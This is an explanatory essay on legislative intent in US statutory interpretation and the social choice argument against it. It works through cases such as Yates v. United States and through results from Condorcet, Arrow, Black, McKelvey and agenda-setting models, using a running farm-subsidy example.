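# Collective legislative intent and the social choice argument against it

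## What is legislative intent, and who looks for it?

Lawyers use "legislative intent" to mean what a legislature, as a body, meant or decided by passing a statute. American courts have long claimed to follow it. In *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015), the legal scholar John Manning cites an 1812 Supreme Court opinion that made it a court's duty "to effect the intention of the legislature", and a 1975 opinion that used much the same formula. Officials who enforce statutes and lawyers who advise on them also look for legislative intent, and AI systems now read statutes too.

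Judges look for legislative intent because, under the Constitution, elected legislators make the law and judges, who are unelected in the federal courts, apply it. Valerie Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, a guide for members of Congress and their staff, calls the prevailing view "legislative supremacy": the judge acts as the legislature's faithful agent and does not substitute her own policy. She can do this only if the legislature made a choice for her to follow. Several hundred legislators who disagree, bargain and vote for different reasons may produce a text without sharing any view on the question that later reaches a court. Intent scepticism is the position that, on such questions, there is no collective intent to find. Its most technical version comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

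### How a bill becomes a statute

In the US Congress, a member introduces a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate. The bill then goes to a committee, a small group of members who specialise in the subject. The committee may hold hearings, rewrite the bill or decline to advance it. If it approves the bill, it usually sends the full chamber a written report explaining what the bill does. The chamber then debates the bill, may amend it, and votes on it. The other chamber follows a similar process and often passes a different text.

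Both chambers must then pass the same text. They can send amendments back and forth, or they can appoint negotiators to write a compromise, called the conference report, which each chamber accepts or rejects. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Overrides rarely succeed, so Congress typically has to accommodate the President's position earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*. Manning adds less visible obstacles: the threat of a filibuster (prolonged debate that can stop a bill in the Senate), the scarcity of floor time, and the Senate's habit of speeding up votes by unanimous consent, which gives any one senator a chance to object. Many people who wrote none of a bill have therefore shaped it because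 they could block it.

In a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's, the ministers who propose most bills normally also lead the majority in the elected chamber, so fewer people can stop or rewrite a bill.

### Four things that go by the name of intent

Congress passed section 1519 of the US federal criminal code in 2002 as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its response to the collapse of the energy company Enron. Anyone who knowingly destroys, conceals, falsifies or makes a false entry in "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to twenty years in prison. Language Log's *SCOTUS*, a post on a linguistics blog, describes how prosecutors charged a fisherman named Yates under this section. An officer had found undersized fish on his boat, and after the officer left, Yates told a crew member to throw them overboard. In 2015 the Supreme Court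 decided for Yates by five votes to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *Yates v. United States*, the Court held that a "tangible object" is one used to record or preserve information.

Someone who asks what Congress intended about the fish could be asking what the words mean, what members hoped for, what Congress decided as a body, or what goal the statute serves.

Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed about the meaning of the words "tangible object". Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, relied on everyday usage, in which a tangible object is "a discrete thing that possesses physical form". ABA Journal's *Is a fish a 'tangible object'?* reports her observation that a fish is one. Her opinion noted that lower courts had already applied the phrase to a corpse and a cement mixer. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote for four of the five justices in the majority, looked at the neighbouring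 verbs. The New York Times quoted her as saying from the bench that one may fry a fish, "but may one falsify, or make a false entry in the sea dwelling creatures?"

One member of Congress may have hoped to jail accountants who shred ledgers, another to close a general gap in the law on obstruction, and a third to be seen doing something about Enron before an election. None of these hopes settles what the phrase means. Congress certainly decided to adopt these words and this maximum sentence, but it did not necessarily decide anything about fish.

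The goal of section 1519 can be stated in more than one way, and whether the fish are covered depends on which statement one accepts. Ginsburg wrote that Congress had "trained its attention on corporate and accounting deception and cover-ups", which would exclude the fish. But a prosecutor could just as well say that the goal was to stop people destroying evidence, which would include them. The Court's reading of the statute matches neither version exactly. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Sarbanes-Oxley's Document Destruction Provision, But Not That Much*, a law firm's note on the case, repeats Kagan's point that the section would still apply to a fisherman who shredded his vessel's log, though he has nothing to do with corporate fraud.

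The senses of "intent" can differ even in a legislature of one, as the philosopher Gerald Mac Callum showed in *Legislative Intent* (1966). He split the question "what was the legislator's intent?" into seven, including whether the legislator meant to enact anything at all, how he expected readers to understand his words, what he wanted the statute to achieve, and what he wanted it to do for his own career. Such a legislator can go wrong in two ways. Readers may not understand his words as he expected, or they may understand and obey them without bringing about the result he wanted. A judge who always reads a statute so that it achieves its goal is correcting the second kind of mistake, and may arrive at a reading the legislator never expected. Mac Callum granted that the legislator might be delighted with this reading, but doubted that one could call it fidelity to his intentions without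 further argument.

### Three ways of reading, and one disputed source

Under the older approach, intentionalism, judges look for actual intent, meaning what the legislators decided about the question or would have decided had it come up. In 1983, Richard Posner, a federal judge, described the judge's task as "imaginative reconstruction", in which she tries to think as the enacting legislators did and asks how they would have wanted the statute applied.

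Purposivists read a statute to advance the purpose that reasonable legislators would have had in passing it, and make no claim about what the actual legislators had in mind. Textualists read a statute as a reasonable reader would understand its enacted words in context, even when its purpose supports a different reading. They do consider purpose, but only as far as the text makes it evident.

Brannon illustrates the difference with a 2006 case, *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy*. A federal law on the education of disabled children let parents who won a suit against a school district recover "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". Two parents who had won also wanted to recover what they had paid an expert. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, rejected their claim because an expert's fee is not an attorney's fee. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, relying on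 records from Congress and on the law's basic purpose of giving disabled children a good public education. He conceded that his reading was "linguistically the less natural".

Few cases divide neatly between the two approaches, because most judges draw on both. In *Yates*, Ginsburg argued from the neighbouring words and also from the Enron scandal, which had prompted Congress to pass the statute.

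The records Breyer used are legislative history: committee reports, debates, earlier drafts and other documents from when Congress was considering the bill. Courts consult them to learn what problem the bill was meant to solve, to check whether an odd-looking phrase had a technical sense in the trade concerned, or to confirm a reading the judge has reached by other means. Judges generally trust committee reports more than speeches by members who didn't sponsor the bill.

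Courts have occasionally relied on such records to depart from the apparent meaning of the text. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court considered an employer's plan to bring more Black workers into a training programme. The Court accepted that the Civil Rights Act's ban on racial discrimination, read literally, arguably forbade the plan. But it upheld the plan, citing senators' statements and a committee report as evidence of the Act's purpose.

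Textualists object that nobody enacted the committee report. A minority of members produces it, and anyone who expects judges to read it has a motive to plant something there. The records also contradict each other, so a judge can cite whichever ones support her view, which Judge Harold Leventhal compared to "looking over a crowd and picking out your friends". But Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff who draft legislation, and found that they regard committee reports as at least as important as the statutory text in shaping how legislators understand a bill. Manning accepts the finding but denies that it settles anything, because the legislators who read the report still chose to vote on the text. He seems right on this limited point, since a survey of what members read can't establish which document binds a judge.

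### Radin's objection, and the presumption that replaced intent

In 1930, Max Radin made the classic case against looking for actual intent. He was a legal realist, which means he held that judges inevitably make policy when they decide hard cases. Applied to the fish, his argument is that Congress had an intent only if several hundred members pictured the same range of situations when they read "tangible object", including the one that later reached court, and all set the same limits on what the phrase covered. Radin thought the chance of such agreement infinitesimally small.

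He also argued that even if a shared intent existed, a judge would have no evidence of it. It might be possible to learn everything in the mind of the person who drafted a bill, or of a committee of half a dozen who approved each word. But when the full legislature accepts the draft, most members outwardly do nothing but go along with it, and people go along for hundreds of reasons.

Radin's argument is strong against the claim that Congress settled the hard case, but weaker as a general claim that legislatures intend nothing. People form intentions about kinds of things without picturing each instance. Someone who bans dogs from a café has banned the next dog that comes in, whether or not she imagined it. No one seriously doubts that members who voted for section 1519 meant it to cover a shredded ledger. The argument is strongest where it is unclear whether a phrase applies, though those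 are the cases that lead to lawsuits.

James Landis replied in the same year. He distinguished intent as intended meaning from intent as purpose, and argued that legislatures ordinarily have an intended meaning, which the records of their proceedings often make clear. Mac Callum, writing thirty-six years later, was unimpressed by the followers of either man. He objected that those who sided with Radin stopped talking about intent but kept talking freely about the "purposes" and "policies" of statutes, without showing that Radin's arguments did not also apply to those.

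Henry Hart and Albert Sacks of Harvard Law School had by then offered a way around the difficulty in their teaching materials, *The Legal Process*. The materials circulated in mimeograph from 1958 and were not published in either man's lifetime, but they were a major influence on American legal thought until the early 1970s, according to Kennedy (2022), in *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought*.

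Hart and Sacks accepted almost all of Radin's argument. They wrote that in a hard case the "overwhelming probability" is that the legislature gave the matter no particular thought and had no intent about it. Nor did they see how a judge could work out what the legislature would have done, since that might mean weighing up the pressure groups of the day. They proposed that she instead presume that the legislature consisted of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", unless the contrary unmistakably appeared. She would then attribute to the statute a purpose that such people could have had, and resolve the doubt to serve that purpose.

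Radin's objection doesn't apply here, because the presumption isn't a claim about anyone's mind. But in *Yates*, reasonable legislators could have wanted either to stop corporate cover-ups or to protect evidence of every kind, and a judge can't tell which from the presumption alone. The presumption is also hardest to believe when a statute is a deal between people with opposing purposes.

### A doubt shared by rival schools

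Manning shows that scepticism about legislative intent predates the textualists of the 1980s and extended well beyond them. Besides Radin, and Hart and Sacks, he quotes Harry Willmer Jones, who wrote in 1940 that legislative intention is a fiction in the great majority of cases if it means the members' will about each particular dispute. These criticisms all appeared before social choice theory reached the law reviews.

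Later writers who were unsympathetic to textualism reached similar conclusions, also without using a theorem. In 1986 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked whose mental states should count, and whether they included those of members who voted against the bill, the President who signed it, or the lobbyists who pressed for it. He also asked whether a judge who knew every legislator's intentions should follow those of the majority, the largest group, or an imaginary average member. He argued that no fact about the legislators answers these questions, so someone has to decide, on grounds of political principle, what counts as the legislature's intention.

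Manning, himself a textualist, concludes that "legislative intent" is a useful metaphor, and that the schools are really arguing about the proper roles of courts and legislatures. This conclusion helps textualism, which cannot be faulted for failing to find actual intent if no method can find it. His quotations support his claim that doubt about actual intent was common, but not everyone shared it. In 1992, Breyer acknowledged the difficulties but still thought it possible to ascribe an intent to Congress.

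### What social choice theory added

Radin's objection would lose much of its force if every member had recorded a view on the disputed question before the vote. The social choice argument is stronger because it applies even if a judge knows exactly how each member ranked every possible version of a bill. Majority voting might still yield no winner, since one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. Which version becomes law then depends on the order of the votes and who sets it, and a different order could have produced a different law without anyone changing their mind. Members also trade votes, so a provision can pass although most of them would have rejected it by itself. On this view, the enacted text is the result of a procedure and may not reflect any opinion held by the group. Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor, brought the argument into statutory interpretation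 in 1983, and the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle gave it the slogan "Congress is a 'they', not an 'it'" in 1992.

The conclusion depends on the answers to these questions:

- Can majority preferences really run in a circle when every individual member's preferences are perfectly orderly?
- How far can the person who controls the agenda steer the result?
- Does this happen in real legislatures, and how often?
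- By what means do provisions pass that lack majority support of their own?
- If all of it does happen, does it follow that the legislature had no intent, or only that its intent is harder to identify than judges used to assume?

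## How can a majority prefer A to B, B to C and C to A?

Suppose a chamber of 435 members is considering a bill to subsidise farmers and an amendment that would cap the payment to any one farm. The result can be the amended bill (A), the original bill (B) or no bill, which leaves the status quo (Q). The members fall into three blocs of 145.

Members from districts with small farms want the subsidy and like the cap, so they rank the options A, B, Q. Members from districts with large farms want the original bill, but they think a capped subsidy would be worse than nothing because it would mostly help their voters' smaller rivals. They rank the options B, Q, A. The third bloc wants to save money, so it prefers no bill, then the cheaper, capped version, and ranks the options Q, A, B.

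The members then vote on the options two at a time:

| Vote | Small-farm bloc | Large-farm bloc | Savings bloc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins, 290 to 145 |
| B against Q | B | B | Q | B wins, 290 to 145 |
| Q against A | A | Q | Q | Q wins, 290 to 145 |

A majority prefers the amended bill to the original, another prefers the original to no bill, and a third prefers no bill to the amended one. This voting cycle arises even though each legislator's preferences are consistent, because a different pair of blocs makes up each majority. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered the paradox in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces its subject with the same pattern of rankings.

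No option beats every other in a one-against-one vote, so the chamber has no Condorcet winner and the result depends on the order of the votes. If A becomes law, a judge who could read every member's mind would find that 290 of them preferred no bill. If B becomes law, she would find that 290 preferred A. She can't apply the version most members wanted, because every version loses to another option.

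Disagreement alone doesn't produce a cycle. If the savings bloc thought the cap too expensive to administer and ranked the options Q, B, A, then B would beat both A and Q, even though each bloc would still have a different favourite. A cycle can also be harmless. Grofman (1993) points out in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics* that majorities can cycle among some options while another option beats all of them. If a fourth farm bill beat A, B and Q, the chamber would still have a clear favourite despite the cycle among those three.

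### What Arrow proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule could do better than majority voting. He was looking for a rule that takes each person's ranking of the options and produces one ranking for the group. He proved that if there are at least two people (and a finite number of them) and at least three options, no rule can meet all of the following conditions, given here in their modern form:

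- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
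- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails in the farm bill case. A rule that copied one member's ranking would meet every condition except non-dictatorship.

The independence condition excludes rival voting methods such as the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Counting each bloc as one voter, A, B and Q get three points each, so they tie instead of forming a cycle. Suppose the small-farm bloc then comes to like the original bill less and ranks the options A, Q, B. Q rises to four points and A stays at three, so the group now prefers no bill to the amended bill, even though no bloc has changed its mind about which of those two is better.

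Arrow later argued that a group should have a ranking because it makes the group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it. A judge would need this independence to infer the chamber's preferences from its decision. James Buchanan had objected in 1954 that Arrow was expecting from a group the kind of rationality that belongs to a person. Grofman adds that groups often need less than a full ranking, because it may be enough to pick the best option or to separate acceptable options from unacceptable ones. When a legislature passes a single bill, it doesn't claim to have ranked all the others.

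Arrow's theorem is about what a rule can guarantee. Three people can rank three options in 2,197 combinations if ties are allowed, and a rule fails the first two conditions together if even one of those combinations leads to a cycle. The theorem doesn't establish how many combinations lead to cycles or how likely those combinations are. The political scientists Lupia and McCubbins make this point in *Lost in Translation* (2005) against Shepsle and other scholars who invoke the theorem in the debate over legislative intent. Without ties, there are 216 combinations, and majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of them. These figures don't estimate how often real legislators' preferences produce a cycle, since those preferences aren't drawn at random.

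Lupia and McCubbins go too far, though, when they write that the theorem allows a rule to satisfy all the other conditions for every combination of preferences but one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow knew he could prove the impossibility without a fully unrestricted domain, although the proof still needs a lot of variety in people's preferences. Ruling out a single unusual combination therefore isn't a general remedy. Looking for a pattern that legislators' preferences share is more promising.

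### One issue and the member in the middle

Duncan Black, another economist, found such a pattern in 1948. Suppose the only question is how much to spend on the subsidy, and the five members of a committee would ideally spend 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90 million dollars. Each member likes an amount less the further it is above her ideal, and less the further it is below it. Black called such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of how much a member likes each amount rises to one peak and then falls. The two sides needn't be equally steep, so the member who wants 40 might prefer 60 to 30, or the reverse.

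The member who wants 40 million is the median voter, because two colleagues want less and two want more. If someone proposes 60 million instead of 40, the members at 10, 20 and 40 all vote against it. If someone proposes 30, the members at 40, 70 and 90 vote against it. Any other amount loses to 40 million in the same way, so 40 million is the Condorcet winner.

Black proved that majorities never cycle when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line. The median voter's favorite option then beats every other. With an even number, there can be ties, and there is usually a short range of options that nothing beats.

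Black's theorem doesn't apply to the farm bill because no ordering of the three options along a line makes every bloc's preferences single-peaked. With single-peaked preferences, nobody can rank the middle option last, because a member whose ideal is at one end likes the option at the other end even less. But each of the three options is some bloc's last choice, so none can go in the middle. The cap has introduced a second issue, since members now disagree about who should get the money as well as how much to spend.

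### Two issues and a balance that rarely holds

With two issues, one can plot a bill as a point on a map, with the size of the subsidy on one axis and the level of the cap on the other. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) sets out the standard version, in which each member has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two bills is closer to it.

Suppose there are three members whose ideal points form a triangle. Any bill on the map lies off the line through at least one side of the triangle. Moving the bill straight towards that line brings it closer to the members at both ends of the side, who hold two of the three votes. Every bill therefore loses to some other bill, even though each member simply prefers bills closer to their own ideal point.

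In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when no change to a bill can win a majority. If the number of members is odd and no two share an ideal point, the bill must sit exactly on one member's ideal point. The other members must form pairs whose ideal points lie on opposite sides of the bill, on a straight line through it. No change can then please both members of a pair, and the member whose ideal point is the bill opposes every change, so none gets a majority.

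If one member's ideal point moves slightly off her line, the balance is lost. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar say in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (1980) that such an equilibrium exists "only under the most restrictive" conditions, and they prove a corresponding result for electorates large enough to treat as a continuous spread of voters. Miller notes that the condition is less strict when several members share an ideal point. That could matter where party discipline is tight.

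Requiring more than a bare majority also helps. If there are two issues and a bill needs more than two-thirds of the votes to replace another, there is always at least one bill that no other can replace. Often a much smaller increase is enough. Miller looked at two simulated chambers of 435 members, one with members scattered around a centre and the other split into two camps. In both, such a bill existed once a change needed 230 votes, twelve more than a bare majority.

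### How far a chain of majorities can lead

If every bill loses to some other bill, a series of votes might move far from where it started. Suppose three members divide 100 units among themselves by majority vote, each caring only about her own share. They start with (34, 33, 33). The first two members prefer (50, 50, 0) and vote for it. The first and third prefer (60, 0, 40) to that. The second now has nothing, so she joins the third in voting for (0, 10, 90). The first two members would now both gain by going back to (34, 33, 33), and the cycle can start again. Any division can be defeated, because the other two can always outvote a member who has a share and split it between them.

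McKelvey proved in 1976, and under broader assumptions in 1979, that the cycle generally spreads over the whole map of policies unless some bill is unbeatable, which Plott had shown to be very unlikely. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) shows that a series of majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other, including points that everyone likes less than the starting point.

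The division of 100 units is a simpler game. Members care only about their own shares, and because they always hand out the full 100, no division is worse for everyone than another. On McKelvey's map, members care about the whole policy, and they can all agree that one bill is worse than another.

A chamber could still arrive at such a bill, as the farm bill shows. A fourth option, D, could add some pointless paperwork to the amended bill. Everyone likes D slightly less than A, but the savings bloc prefers it to the original bill because the cap saves more than the paperwork costs. A majority prefers Q to A, a majority prefers B to Q, and the small-farm and savings blocs prefer D to B. These three majority votes would take the chamber from A to D, although all 435 members prefer A to D.

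Miller explains why such a cycle can happen across a whole map. When no bill is unbeatable, every bill loses to at least one that is further from the centre of the members' ideal points, so a chain of votes can move outwards. Once the chain is far enough out, the bill it started from beats the latest one, which completes the cycle.

McKelvey's chains reach so far because they make large jumps back and forth across the map. Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem, which Miller complains is often confused with McKelvey's, concerns chains that must move continuously, by tiny changes. With two issues, such a chain stays more or less within the area where no alternative would suit everybody better, so it wouldn't end at a bill like D. With more issues, it can leave that area.

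McKelvey assumed very little about what members want. Their preferences must be continuous, so that a small change to a bill only slightly changes how much they like it, and no two members' preferences may coincide in any part of the map. His assumptions about voting are much stronger. To steer the chamber anywhere, someone must know every member's preferences, and members must always vote for whichever bill is closer to what they want, without considering later votes.

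Lupia and McCubbins add that in McKelvey's model another vote takes no time or effort, and everyone knows exactly what each bill will do. They show that outcomes can become stable if change does take time and effort, or if members are unsure of its consequences. In the division game, suppose each new vote takes effort that every member values at 17 units. The division (34, 33, 33) would then be safe, because two members would overturn it only if each expected to get more than 50, and there are only 100 units to share. But some divisions would still be unstable. For example, (50, 50, 0) would lose to (70, 0, 30), which leaves the first and third members better off even after subtracting 17 units each.

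### What limits the disorder

These theorems alarmed many political theorists. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (1982) described the "mischief" they had caused and paraphrased their message as the claim that when majority rule breaks down, "it breaks down completely". Later work suggests that even when majorities cycle, a chamber is unlikely to move as far as McKelvey's chains allow.

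One reason is that most chambers come close to Plott's balance without achieving it. Under perfect balance, every line across the map with no more than half of the members on either side would pass through one point. Usually the lines only come close to doing so, and the smallest circle that touches them all is called the yolk. If its radius is r, each vote can take a chain at most 2r further from the centre. When r is one-hundredth of the distance to some extreme bill, a chain that starts at the centre needs at least 50 votes to reach that bill. Feld, Grofman and Miller concluded that it is much easier to steer a chamber towards the centre than away from it.

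The yolk also tends to shrink as a chamber grows. In Miller's simulations with randomly scattered members, its radius in a chamber of several hundred was about a quarter of its radius in most small groups. But when he polarised the chamber, placing 218 members in one cluster and 217 in another, the yolk was much larger and lay against the inner edge of the majority's cluster. Moving one member from the larger cluster to the smaller would make the yolk jump to the other side. Miller says this arrangement closely resembles the modern House of Representatives, so the result for scattered members is less reassuring there.

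The most important limit comes from the uncovered set, an idea Miller introduced in 1980. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers. In the farm bill, A covers D because A beats D and also beats B, the only option that D beats. Anyone who wants to defeat B by proposing D would do better to propose A, which also defeats B and which everyone prefers to D.

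This matters because several different procedures lead to outcomes in the uncovered set. In *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social choice* (1986), McKelvey showed that the set contains the outcomes expected under three quite different arrangements, including an election between two candidates and bargaining within a small committee. The usual procedure for amendments also leads there if members vote strategically, looking ahead and voting against their true preference at one stage to get a better final result. On the map, the uncovered set never extends more than 4r from the centre of the yolk, and Miller found that its edge is generally at about 2r to 2.5r. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the set.

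When there is no Condorcet winner, the uncovered set narrows the possibilities without selecting one. In the farm bill example, it excludes D but keeps A, B and Q. A beats B but doesn't cover it, because B beats Q and A doesn't. A judge could be confident that the chamber wouldn't choose a bill that everyone thought worse than an available alternative, but she still couldn't say whether its members, as a body, wanted the cap.

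## How much can the person who sets the agenda decide?

Each version of the farm bill loses to another, so the result depends on what the chamber votes on and in what order. The agenda setter is whoever decides these two things. In the US Congress, that might be a committee chair, the Speaker of the House or the leaders of the majority party.

Suppose members vote sincerely, always backing whichever of the two options in front of them they like better. With the three blocs of 145 members, the agenda setter can produce any result she wants by choosing the order:

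| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B: A wins | A against Q: Q wins | No bill (Q) |
| B against Q: B wins | B against A: A wins | Amended bill (A) |
| Q against A: Q wins | Q against B: B wins | Original bill (B) |

The option that waits until the second vote always wins, because the only option that could beat it has already lost.

Members who think ahead wouldn't vote this way. In the top row's order, which Congress usually follows, they vote on the amendment and then on the bill. They know that in the last vote the amended bill (A) would lose to no bill (Q), while the original bill (B) would beat it. Choosing A over B in the first vote therefore leads to Q. The small-farm bloc prefers B to Q, so its members vote against the cap even though the amended bill is their favourite. The large-farm bloc also votes against the cap, and the original bill becomes law.

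The record would show that the chamber rejected the cap by 290 votes to 145, even though 290 members preferred the bill with the cap to the bill without it. Judges sometimes treat a rejected amendment as evidence of what the legislature didn't want, and a judge who did so here would get the majority's preference backwards.

The agenda setter can still get any of the three results when members look ahead and vote strategically, though she needs a different order for each. Starting with B against Q then leads to no bill, and starting with Q against A leads to the amended bill.

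With more options, strategic voting usually does limit her. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, describes the usual view that an agenda setter is close to a dictator when members vote sincerely and much weaker when they vote strategically. The article objects that this view covers only agendas like those in the table. Congress often uses other kinds, and when the model includes them, the agenda setter regains influence even over strategic members.

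### Take it or leave it

An agenda setter can have great power even when there is no cycle. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied decisions on a single issue, how much to spend. By Black's theorem, the median voter's favourite amount would beat every other, but it can win only if someone proposes it. Romer and Rosenthal asked what happens when one person makes a single proposal that nobody can amend, and the status quo stays in force if it fails.

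Suppose the median member of a legislature wants to spend 50 million dollars, the status quo is 20 million and the agenda setter wants 90 million. Each member prefers whichever amount is closer to her ideal. A proposal of 90 would fail, because it is 40 away from the median member's ideal and the status quo is only 30 away. The most the agenda setter can get is 80, which is as far from 50 as the status quo is. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, so the median member supports 80, along with everyone who wants to spend more.

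If the status quo is 50, the agenda setter can't get any increase, since the median member and everyone who wants less would vote no. If the status quo is 0, the median member would accept anything up to 100, so the agenda setter proposes 90 and gets what she wants. Her power depends on how bad the status quo is for the median member.

If the agenda setter may spend 40 million without asking anyone, the most she can persuade the chamber to approve is 60 million, which is much closer than 80 million to what the median member wants. As Romer and Rosenthal point out, voters can be better off when an official has some power to tax them without their consent.

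Their own agenda setter was someone like a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that residents will approve in a referendum. They suggested Oregon as a test case because a school district there could raise a certain amount without a vote, set by a formula that started from the district's spending in 1916.

A later change in the law provided a cleaner test. Before 1987, an Oregon district whose proposal failed often had little or nothing to fall back on. From 1987 to 1990, it could spend at least as many dollars as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this guarantee sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with a low fallback. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from referendums. Unlike residents voting in a referendum, legislators can bargain with the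 agenda setter or try to amend her proposal. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

Where the model does fit, a judge can learn only a limited amount from the vote. When the chamber moves from 20 to 80, a majority has shown that it doesn't prefer the old law to the new one. But a majority would have preferred 30, 50 or 70 to 80. If the words of the statute could mean either 60 or 80, the median member would prefer the judge to choose 60, though the agenda setter would never have offered it.

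### Rules that keep an outcome stable

Majorities can cycle easily, yet legislatures don't keep overturning their own decisions. Shepsle argued in 1979 that this is because real legislatures, unlike those in the theorems, don't let every proposal compete with every other. They divide the work among committees, give each committee its own subjects and restrict the amendments members can offer. The result may be what he called a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that is stable because the rules keep the proposals that could defeat it from coming to a vote.

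Suppose three members disagree about the size of the farm subsidy, in millions of dollars, and the cap on payments to any one farm, in thousands. Their ideal combinations are (10, 40), (40, 10) and (70, 70). One committee handles the subsidy and another handles the cap, and the chamber can change only one of these amounts at a time.

The combination (40, 40) is then stable. One member wants a smaller subsidy, one wants a larger one and one wants no change, so no change to the subsidy gets two votes. The same is true of the cap. But the first two members both prefer (35, 35), which is about 25 units from each of their ideals instead of 30. They have the votes to pass it, and only the rule against changing the subsidy and the cap at once stops them.

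Committees can also protect the status quo by gatekeeping, which means refusing to send a bill to the full chamber. Suppose that on a single issue the status quo is 40, the chamber's median member wants 50, and most of the committee wants 30. If the committee sends out a bill, the chamber will amend it to 50, so the committee does nothing and the law stays at 40. A judge who took Congress's silence as approval of the existing law would be following the committee's wishes rather than the majority's.

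Shepsle and Weingast, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, thought that gatekeeping and the right to make the first proposal weren't enough to explain why committees are powerful. Other members can amend the committee's bill or use a discharge petition, which takes a bill away from the committee if a majority of the House signs it. The conference report is harder to get around because members can't amend it, so committee members who help negotiate it can make the chamber a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

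William Riker, a political scientist, doubted that rules could end the cycle. If members know which law each rule leads to, they will choose rules for the laws they produce. Suppose the three farm blocs vote sincerely on bills and have to choose one of the orders in the table. One majority prefers the order leading to A over the order leading to B, another prefers the order leading to B over the order leading to Q, and a third prefers the order leading to Q over the order leading to A. Majority preferences therefore cycle over the rules as they did over the bills, and whoever loses under the current rule has a reason to try to change it. For this reason, Riker (1980) called institutions "congealed tastes" in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*.

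Members of Congress have fought over control of the agenda. Aldrich and Shepsle (1997), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, describe one such fight from 1961, when Democrats controlled the House and a new Democratic president wanted to pass liberal legislation. Bills had to get past the Rules Committee, where four Republicans and two southern Democrats held half of the twelve seats and could block them. Speaker Sam Rayburn proposed adding three seats, which would give his side a majority of eight to seven. The House agreed by 217 to 212. His victory was still incomplete, because his chief opponent remained chair and one of the new members wasn't always a reliable ally.

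Even if Riker is right, rules can be more stable than policies. Someone who changes a rule to win one vote may regret it later, because the same rule will apply to hundreds of other bills. Riker called institutions "unstable constants". In *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) asked whether rules are "too wobbly a foundation", given that people also break and reinterpret them. A judge may only need the rules to have stayed the same while a particular bill was passing. She could then work out which alternatives members had a chance to vote on, but she still couldn't assume that they would have rejected the others.

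### An agenda setter who makes it up as she goes

Many older models require the agenda setter to announce all her proposals before voting starts. In 1984, Shepsle and Weingast showed that if members vote strategically, she can then get only those options that the status quo doesn't cover, in Miller's sense. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, asked what happens if she can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. This gives her more flexibility, but she can no longer commit to a proposal that she won't want to make when the time comes.

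The farm bill shows how much an agenda setter can achieve. All 435 members prefer A to option D, the amended bill with some pointless paperwork added. Suppose the chair has no vote and ranks the options D, A, B, Q, from best to worst. She might like D best because the paperwork would bring business to a firm in her district. No bill has passed yet, and she can make two proposals.

She starts by proposing B, the original bill. If members reject it, she will propose it again in the final round, and it will become law because it is the only option that beats Q. If they accept it, she will use the final round to propose D, which beats B. The first vote is therefore a choice between D and B. The small-farm and savings blocs prefer D, so they vote for B in the first round and for D in the final one. The savings bloc has to vote for the option it likes least, and the large-farm bloc has to vote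 against its favourite.

All 435 members would rather have had A than D, but the chair never proposed A. Members who vote strategically can avoid a bill like D under the usual amendment procedure only if someone can put A to a vote.

The chair couldn't have done this if A had already been the law, because no majority would have replaced it with D. Ali and colleagues call a situation manipulable if this kind of obstacle never arises, meaning that for every policy except the agenda setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. They prove that, given enough rounds, she can get her favourite policy from every starting point if the situation is manipulable, but not from some starting points if it isn't. If the number of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, she needs at most one round fewer than the number of options.

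Ali and colleagues give an example with four options, in which the status quo is the agenda setter's least favourite. If she has to fix her proposals in advance, as in the older model, the best she can get is her second choice. If she can choose them as she goes, she gets her first choice in three rounds.

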